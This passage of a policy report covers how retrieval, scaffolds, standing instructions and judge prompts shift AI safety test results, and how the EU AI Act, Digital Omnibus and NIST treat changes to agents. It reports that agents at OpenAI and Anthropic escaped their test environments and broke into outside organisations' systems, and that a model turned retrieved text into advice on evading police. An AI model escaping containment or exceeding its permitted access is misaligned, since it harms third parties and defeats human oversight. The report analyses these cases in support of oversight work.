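| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs led to unsafe answers much more often than safe ones did, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when it was given safe paragraphs. In a sample of these answers, An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping a pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their training, although they had been told to use only the documents.

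The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked on their own, and that it does not fully carry over to the different task of summarising supplied documents. This fits their finding that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

Gemma 7B looked like an exception mostly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions even though the paragraphs it had received contained the answers. A developer who replaced it with a more capable model could lose some safety that this weakness had provided by accident.

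In the experiment, the prompts with documents also had different instructions from the prompts without them, so some of the effect may come from the instructions. The experiment also tested only models from 2023 and 2024.

### Later tests of retrieval

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents on subjects such as botanical gardens.

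Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen 2.5 was clearly less safe. An's most surprising result, that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe, therefore seems to depend on the model. All five models were safer with random documents than with none, partly because they replied that they could not find the information. A longer input alone therefore does not explain the problem.

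*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a more general effect when models fetched web pages with a tool. Across eight open models, the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Pages on unrelated subjects did not raise the score.

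The score also varied with how the page reached the model. It averaged 2.47 when the software pasted the page into the prompt, 2.66 when the model fetched the same page itself, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. These differences are modest, but they suggest that moving from a fixed retrieval pipeline to agentic search can change a product's safety even if the model and the documents stay the same.

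Neither study included the leading models of late 2026. Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models. Pages arguing against the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, and those of two Gemini models by about 0.4 and 0.6. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the vendors' terms of service, so outsiders know least about the products that most people use. Saravanan and Fraser asked researchers with internal access to run the tests.

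### Scaffolds and standing instructions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. One scaffold let the model reason and call simple tools in a loop, and another had a second run of the model criticise the first answer. On average, each of these two scaffolds lowered the safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

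The third scaffold divided each question into smaller ones, had separate runs of the model answer them, and combined the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, but the separate runs hardly ever received the answer options, which probably caused much of the drop. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth recovered nothing.

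The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On a test of whether models avoid agreeing with users just to please them, this scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A regulator could not have predicted either change from the average, and Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration.

Standing instructions can matter even more. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared instructions that stressed safety with instructions that encouraged models to use their tools. GPT-5.2's tool calls were safe in 73% of tests with the first kind and 16% with the second. For Claude, the figures were 95% and 74%. A developer might well switch from the first kind to the second if customers complained that the office assistant was too timid. Instructions can also improve safety. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a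 standard message that raised one model's score on adversarial requests from 55.4 to 67.0.

Scaffolds also affect what a model can do, which matters when the test is for a dangerous ability such as hacking. Testers who use a poor scaffold may certify a model as harmless even though it would be dangerous with better tools.

Starace (2026) found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that changing only the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy on a benchmark of general assistant tasks by up to 28 points. The results did not support his prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at public results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and found a median difference of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffold for the same model. Three entries submitted on different dates named the same scaffold and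 model but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, presumably because the scaffold had changed without being renamed.

Scaffolds can differ even more in cost than in accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that one scaffold sometimes matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. A new scaffold might therefore let an attacker afford a capability that was too expensive last month, even if the model has not changed.

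But a more elaborate scaffold is not always better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither of those commercial scaffolds significantly outperformed METR's simpler ones on this measure. Public leaderboards include many weak scaffolds, so the differences between good ones may be much smaller than 15 points.

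Some reported differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267. That is a difference of four tasks on a 15-task test, and random variation between runs could account for about two of them.

### The wording of the test

Even if the developer changes nothing, the score depends on how the testers phrase their questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

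If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting sixteen right in a row would be 61%. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 78 of 108 answers to one version were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions together. A tester who used only one of those three would have found few errors.

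Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and they tested ability rather than safety. But the same problem can arise in a safety test if a model refuses the testers' version of a harmful request and complies with a version they did not think of.

The answer format also matters. In one part of Gringras's study, models resisted flattering the user 19.6 points more often in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice answers to the same questions. He scored the two formats differently, which may explain some of the gap.

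The way a safety test is scored can change its result substantially. Testers often use a language model as the grader, and *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve versions of the grader's instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. A company that revises its grading prompt between two tests may therefore report an improvement in safety that never happened.

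### How soon a test goes stale

A toy calculation gives a sense of how long a test result describes the current product. Suppose a developer changes the assistant's instructions every 30 days on average and its model every 90 days. The third part is the connection protocol, which changes every 158 days, the average gap between the five revisions of MCP. Assume that each part changes at random, with the same chance every day, and independently of the others. The rates then add up:

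1/30 + 1/90 + 1/158 = 0.03333 + 0.01111 + 0.00633 = 0.05077 changes per day

The average wait for the first change is 1/0.05077, or about 20 days. The chance that nothing has changed after 30 days is e^(−30 × 0.05077), or about 22%. After 90 days it is about 1%.

None of the assumptions is quite right. MCP now has fixed release dates. Changes also come together, since a new model often requires new instructions. If the parts instead changed exactly on schedule and the test were run on a random day, the first change would come about 13 days later on average, and the instructions would certainly change within 30 days.

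The calculation's biggest flaw is that it treats every change as important. Many are harmless, such as a corrected spelling or a new example of a date format. If only one change in ten affected safety, the first such change would come after 197 days on average, and there would be an 86% chance of none in the first 30 days. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely differs between products, so a rule that tests stay valid for a fixed period, such as a month or a year, would be arbitrary.

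### When to test again

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and their co-authors (2026) summarise the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they make no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". People who run evaluations give more specific advice.

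The most direct remedy is to test again whenever a change is likely to matter. A list of triggers for the office assistant might look like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full test |
| New tool that can send, delete or pay | Full test of requests that could use the tool |
| New search method or source of documents | Repeat the harmful questions with retrieval switched on |
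| Edited standing instructions | Short automatic test, then a full one if the score moves |
| New colour for the send button | None |

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of standing instructions, recommends that developers keep dated versions of these instructions and rerun tests after each edit, as they do with other software. A short, inexpensive test can catch a large change. Retrieval raised Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%. At those rates, a test of 200 questions would be expected to find one unsafe answer or none before the change and about 18 after it. The same test would probably miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

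The developer usually decides which changes are significant, and it has a financial incentive to avoid another test. METR, an outside evaluator, made such a decision about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain severe risks, and it extended that judgement to the new model after finding "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (Affordances are the tools and access a model has.) METR based this conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's assertions. A developer's assertions may be an outside evaluator's only way to learn about some changes.

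### Several scaffolds and a safety margin

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model with several scaffolds to evaluate the model itself. Testers evaluating a product can treat the model and its scaffold as a single thing. Gundlach and colleagues similarly would use the customers' scaffold to predict ordinary performance, but would try several and take the best result to find the limit of a model's abilities. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also wants evaluators to look for that limit when they test for dangerous abilities.

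The amount of testing grows quickly as companies add options. A company that offers three models, four scaffolds and five sets of instructions has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. Testing each combination on the 2,617 questions in Gringras's main study would produce 157,020 answers to score. Most companies would have to test a few combinations and hope that the rest behave similarly, but his results on Opus and Llama 4 make that doubtful.

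A safety margin can cover some of what testers leave out. Suppose a developer has promised extra protection for any model that completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If better scaffolds could add 28 points, the largest effect Starace found, the developer should start the extra protection at 22%. METR uses a margin of time. It judged the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by assuming that capabilities would keep growing fast for another six months, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Margins also lead developers to restrict useful products unnecessarily, because many models that score 22% will never reach 50%.

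### Pinned versions

A developer can also slow the changes down by pinning parts, which means fixing their exact versions so that the product keeps using the ones the testers examined until somebody decides to replace them. Pinning works best on the parts that change most often. In the toy calculation, pinning the model and the protocol extends the average wait for the first change from 20 days to only 30, because the instructions still change every month. Pinning just the instructions extends it to 57 days.

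Testers need the vendor's cooperation to keep using the same version of a model, and even professionals have trouble getting it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but Google redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before they could evaluate it. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model he was testing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers did not record the exact model revisions the provider used, so nobody can repeat the experiment precisely. A rule requiring vendors to state the model version with every answer, and to keep that version available for a fixed period, would help testers whatever the model's design.

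Keeping an old version can also be dangerous. A company that had pinned an early version of MCP Inspector, for example, would have kept its severe security flaw. Some parts can't sensibly be pinned. An office assistant would be easy to certify if it searched a frozen copy of last year's contracts, but it wouldn't be very useful.

### After release

Since testers can't try every combination, some failures will appear only in use. Suppose the assistant does something harmful in one request out of 1,000. A test of 300 requests has a 74% chance of finding nothing (0.999³⁰⁰). If employees make 100,000 requests a month, about 100 responses will be harmful, and a company that checks a sample of requests and investigates complaints has a good chance of noticing the problem.

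Monitoring also covers changes that nobody thought to put on the trigger list, such as a new batch of documents. But people may be harmed before anyone notices the problem. Monitoring also takes staff time and creates another store of personal data, since the logs of a personnel assistant contain much of what is in the personnel files. Overseers who rely on a model's visible reasoning may also find that it becomes less informative with the next model.

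The logs are much more useful if each entry records the versions of the model, instructions, tools and documents in use. If harmful responses increase, the company can then find out what changed shortly before, restore the previous version and test the new one properly.

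## The EU AI Act and the layer around the model

In the EU, the decision to retest a changed system is also a legal one, because the AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". Companies were due to start complying on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law postponed the duty to December 2027 at the earliest. That is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the act.

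### The act's dates and the techniques'

| Date | AI Act | Tooling layer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | Retrieval-augmented generation is eleven months old |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | OpenAI tells plugin developers to switch to GPTs |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | OpenAI releases Structured Outputs, and MCP is three months away |
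| August 2025 | Duties for model providers begin | OpenAI gives notice that it will close the Assistants API |
| July 2026 | Amending law delays the high-risk duties (27 July) | MCP drops sessions (28 July) |
| August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine model providers | Assistants API closes |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | MCP is due to have had two more revisions |

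The 2021 proposal covered only AI systems designed for specific purposes, as Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog, so legislators had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. They did not name any retrieval method, prompting technique or tool protocol.

The duties for model providers began on time, but for the first year the Commission could not fully enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after that year ended, mentions that the panel had recently held its first meeting. The panel therefore probably raised few alerts during the year.

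### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the act's requirements.

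Harmonised standards were supposed to explain how to do all this. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to produce them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies could still have complied without standards, but they would have had to work out for themselves what the general wording required and would have lost the presumption of compliance that following a standard brings.

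The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 19 November 2025. It would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if that came first. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These match the final dates in the Commission's proposal.

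A start date that depended on the standards would have given companies some influence over when the law began to bind them, because industry experts do much of the work on standards committees. Fixed dates avoid this, but the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is now in force. It did not delay duties that already applied, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that it added two prohibited practices. The regulation took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, close to the 245 days between the last two revisions of MCP. EU legislators can evidently act as fast as the developers of a software protocol when they face a deadline and the changes are mostly postponements.

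### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In the office assistant, the vendor's large language model is the model. The search index, the standing instructions, the scaffold, the connections to MCP servers and nearly everything else in the tooling layer are parts of the system.

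A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company can be both, because supplying a system for its own use also makes it a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a customer chatbot by building someone else's model into it and offering it under its own brand.

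Model providers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply to a system depend on what people use it for. Few apply to an assistant that finds contracts and drafts emails, and the main one is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. When the Commission prepared its proposal, officials estimated that no duties would apply to 85% of AI systems.

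### Does adding retrieval and tools make a firm a model provider?

A firm might rent a leading model and build its office assistant around it, adding an index of its contracts, a page of instructions and three MCP tools. The assistant can then do things that the model alone could not. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified. The Commission gave an answer in its July 2025 guidelines.

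Under section 3.2 of those guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the firm cannot know or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 10²⁵ / 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

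The firm here has done no training, so its total is zero. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, would fall far short of the threshold. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

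This is a sensible result for the firm, which could not document how somebody else trained the model. But training computation is a poor measure of what new tools or a better scaffold can add. A company that gave a model much better hacking tools without training it further would not become a model provider. Unless the resulting system had a prohibited or high-risk use, the act would impose few obligations on that company, though laws against hacking would still apply.

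### Does it make a substantial modification?

The firm can still take on heavy duties by changing what the assistant is for. If it sets the assistant up to filter job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because recruitment is in point 4(a) of Annex III. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, emphasises that this results from the new purpose, not from any technical change. He is less sure whether the same applies to a personnel department that ranks applicants by hand but has the assistant summarise their CVs. If summarising were enough, many ordinary users of office software could become providers of high-risk systems.

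If the firm instead buys a recruitment system that has already passed a conformity assessment, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) if it makes a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

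| Change to the recruitment system | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Searching the same CVs with grep instead of a vector index | Probably not, unless it makes the rankings less accurate or less fair |
| Reading attendance records and ranking employees for promotion | Probably, because the data and the purpose are both new |
| Adding an MCP tool that sends rejections without human review | Probably, because it weakens human oversight |
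| Moving from MCP 2025-11-25 to MCP 2026-07-28 | Probably not, if the tools and permissions stay the same |
| Replacing the underlying model with a newer version | Depends on what the initial assessment covered |

The promotion and new-model examples come from Schnurr, and the other examples apply the same definition. He suggests that guidance should list changes that may alter a system's risks, including new tools, data sources and scaffolds, and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but was still preparing them when he wrote in June 2026.

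Whether a change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on how the vendor wrote the initial one. A vendor that tested only one search method may need a new assessment when it changes that method, but one that tested several and documented the limits within which they worked can switch between them without one. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since broad assessments take more work at the start and save work later. When a new assessment is needed, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets companies skip tests of anything the modification did not affect.

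This approach could entirely miss some risks that arise when one system depends on another, and the tooling layer has many such dependencies. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The first system's assessment covers the update, but the alarm system now receives scores it was never tested with and may perform worse, even though it hasn't changed.

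Small changes can also add up. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, but suggests checking periodically whether together they have become substantial. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported the series in which his paper appeared, would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial change. The check would make such a definition safer, though he warns that it would also add to companies' costs.

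When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider has to help. The Omnibus made this duty more specific, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that used a general office assistant for recruitment despite such a clause would have all the duties of a provider without any right to the original provider's help.

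Article 25(4) also requires suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and assistance they will give. This would cover a company that sells access to an MCP server, but not a volunteer who publishes one under an open-source licence. The exemption spares volunteers paperwork they could not handle, but it leaves the provider to investigate a component that its author may soon rewrite.

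### Six ways to keep the act current

| Method | Who acts | How long it has taken | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 250 days for the Omnibus | Once |
| Delegated acts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No example to time | Apparently none changed the act before the Omnibus |
| Codes of practice | Outside experts, with Commission approval | About nine months for the model code | Yes, since July 2025 |
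| Harmonised standards | European standards organisations | More than three years since the request | Not ready for August 2026 |
| Guidelines | Commission | Often finished just before the duties begin, or later | Yes, repeatedly |
| Scheduled reviews | Commission | Yearly for the Annex III list | Apparently no change to the act before the Omnibus |

The Commission can use delegated acts to change certain parts of the law without a full legislative procedure, including the uses listed in Annex III and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Emborg supported broad delegation in 2023 as a way to speed up regulation. She acknowledged that it would reduce democratic legitimacy but noted that Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act or take the power back. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the Omnibus the first formal set of amendments to the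 act, which implies that the Commission had not yet used this power to change it.

Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, so the Commission doesn't need to amend it when developers replace vector indexes with agentic search. The computing threshold is more likely to become outdated, because it relies on the assumption that more training means more danger. The Commission can make exceptions by designating individual models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and in deciding it may consider how autonomously a model works and which tools it can use.

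The Commission uses guidelines more than any other method, and they often come very late. It issued the guidelines for model providers on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) announced guidelines on labelling AI content, thirteen days before those rules applied. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that a draft appeared on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. Without the Omnibus, companies would have had to apply the high-risk rules for months with only a draft as guidance.

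### The code of practice and agents

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. A provider that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission says it will consider an update to the code at least every two years, or a rapid one if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm.

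The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it also covers the tools used with those models. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to try to bring out a model's full capabilities, for instance with better scaffolds, tools and prompts. They must at least match what relevant attackers could bring out of the model, and the scaffolds and tools that customers are expected to use. Signatories must also update their risk report if new tools materially change what a model can do. The code lists special communication protocols for agents as a possible safeguard, but does not name MCP or any other protocol.

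This wording should last, because the effort it requires rises with the available technology. A provider that tested with a basic scaffold in 2025 could not defend doing the same once its customers had better ones. The drawback is that providers and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, may disagree about what customers were likely to build. The code also doesn't apply to the firm that adds the tools, since only model providers sign it.

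The European Commission does not consider agents a separate category and holds that the definitions of models and systems already cover them. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the draft high-risk guidelines also cover connected agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

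The hard case is an agent that takes on such a purpose by itself. Suppose a manager tells the office assistant to "sort out the warehouse vacancy", and it decides to read forty CVs and rank them, although nobody set it up as a recruitment system. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) fits this case badly because it assumes that somebody chose the purpose. He asks for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the company using it is responsible.

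The Commission also had to decide in its guidelines when a changed model counts as a new one. For now, it treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, because nobody has found a good boundary between small and large changes. If the original version went on the market before August 2025, the provider therefore has until August 2027 to comply, even for newer releases. Safety testers, however, have good reason to treat each version as different.

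### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's models attacked three organisations. The Commission's new powers took effect a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July.

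The Commission had sent its first reported requests for information by 9 September, asking some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

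On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI that month. Reuters repeated the news the same day, in a report carried by Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

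The law may not support the Commission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question whether the act even covers models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research before release.

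The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks into a real organisation is outside the laboratory, but its escape does not fit that definition well because neither company intended its agent to be there.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The rule about training runs might also help. If the escaped agent used a version of a model that was already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model had left the research stage long before. That argument would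 be much harder to make if the model came from a new training run and nobody outside the company had used it.

The exemption rests on an assumption from product safety law that a product can't do much harm to the public before its maker supplies it. That is usually true of a toaster in a laboratory, but an agent with an internet connection can harm strangers during its first test. The act is weak here because it misjudges when the danger begins, which would be a problem whatever technique the agent used.

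The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how proceedings work. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand as much access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it as the company's own employees have, and possibly more. In urgent cases it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. Using these powers takes expertise, and 40 of the AI Office's staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

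### Broad categories and late details

The act's broad categories have still worked well as techniques changed. Legislators didn't have to rewrite the definition of an AI system to cover agents that call tools. A recruitment system is high-risk whether it finds CVs using vectors, grep or an MCP server. The German guidance on retrieval described particular components, so applying it to a new design took much more interpretation.

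The Act's categories have worked less well where they depend on someone having chosen a purpose for the system. That is why the 2021 proposal missed general-purpose models and why an agent that starts recruiting on its own is hard to classify. The Commission can say that its definitions cover agents, but companies also need to know which duties follow, and for agents that is often still unclear.

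Critics who say that the detail arrives too late are right about the dates. In August 2026, a developer who wanted to know whether a new MCP tool counted as a substantial modification had only the text of Article 3(23) and some lawyers' opinions to go on.

Whether fast-changing techniques caused the delay is less clear. The Commission had asked for standards on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which do not change with each new search technique. The standards organisations missed their deadline for work that would have been slow in any industry. Late guidance can at least cover current products. Guidelines on substantial modification written in 2023 would probably have cited ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI discontinued in 2024.

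The delay leaves people affected by these systems with less protection. Someone whom a recruitment system unfairly rejects in 2026 has rights under the GDPR, but cannot rely on the high-risk duties, which will not apply to such systems for another year. Vendors also have a reason to sell their systems before those duties begin. Under the original timetable, a high-risk system already on the market by 2 August 2026 would generally have come under the act only if its provider significantly modified it later. This cut-off has presumably moved with the duties. A vendor that keeps adding tools and data sources may soon lose the exemption.

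## Agent standards and state laws that name no technique

The US government has mostly published voluntary advice on agents. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that require the largest model developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Both approaches can work without legislators understanding specific techniques such as vector indexes, but neither does much about the small firms that make many of the tools agents use.

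### NIST's initiative on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that publishes much of the voluntary security advice American companies follow. On 17 February 2026 its AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched a programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols that developers maintain together, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), staff hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and develop security tests that could help buyers compare agents. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source software, including agent protocols.

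NIST had already asked the public for information on agent security in January. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools to take discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. The office assistant is therefore covered once it can email Priya, no matter how it found the contract. The German authorities, by contrast, defined a retrieval system by its components, such as a vector database.

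NIST's boundary also leaves out assistants that can only read files. They change nothing outside themselves, but they can still show an employee a colleague's salary.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft asked for this, which would presumably save them work, but so did CSET, a university research centre with no product to sell. Industry comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy asked for technology-neutral guidance that NIST would revise often.

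Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were more specific about technology in their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They proposed a project to show companies how to identify agents, limit their access and log their actions. They listed MCP and OAuth among six standards they might use and invited readers to suggest others. They excluded retrieval-augmented generation and postponed the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources.

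Naming MCP did little harm when the protocol changed in July, because the paper's questions did not depend on sessions. For example, after the revision it was just as hard to work out how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to warn against habits such as giving an agent an employee's own password or an access key that never expires. It also warned that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, and that someone could misuse MCP's elicitation feature to ask for passwords. The remedies are mostly old ones, including a separate identity for each agent, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. A commenter from Atsign, which has a product to promote, agreed about the bad habits but objected, "You do not fix that with guidance." The commenter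 argued that the safe method has to be the easiest one. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

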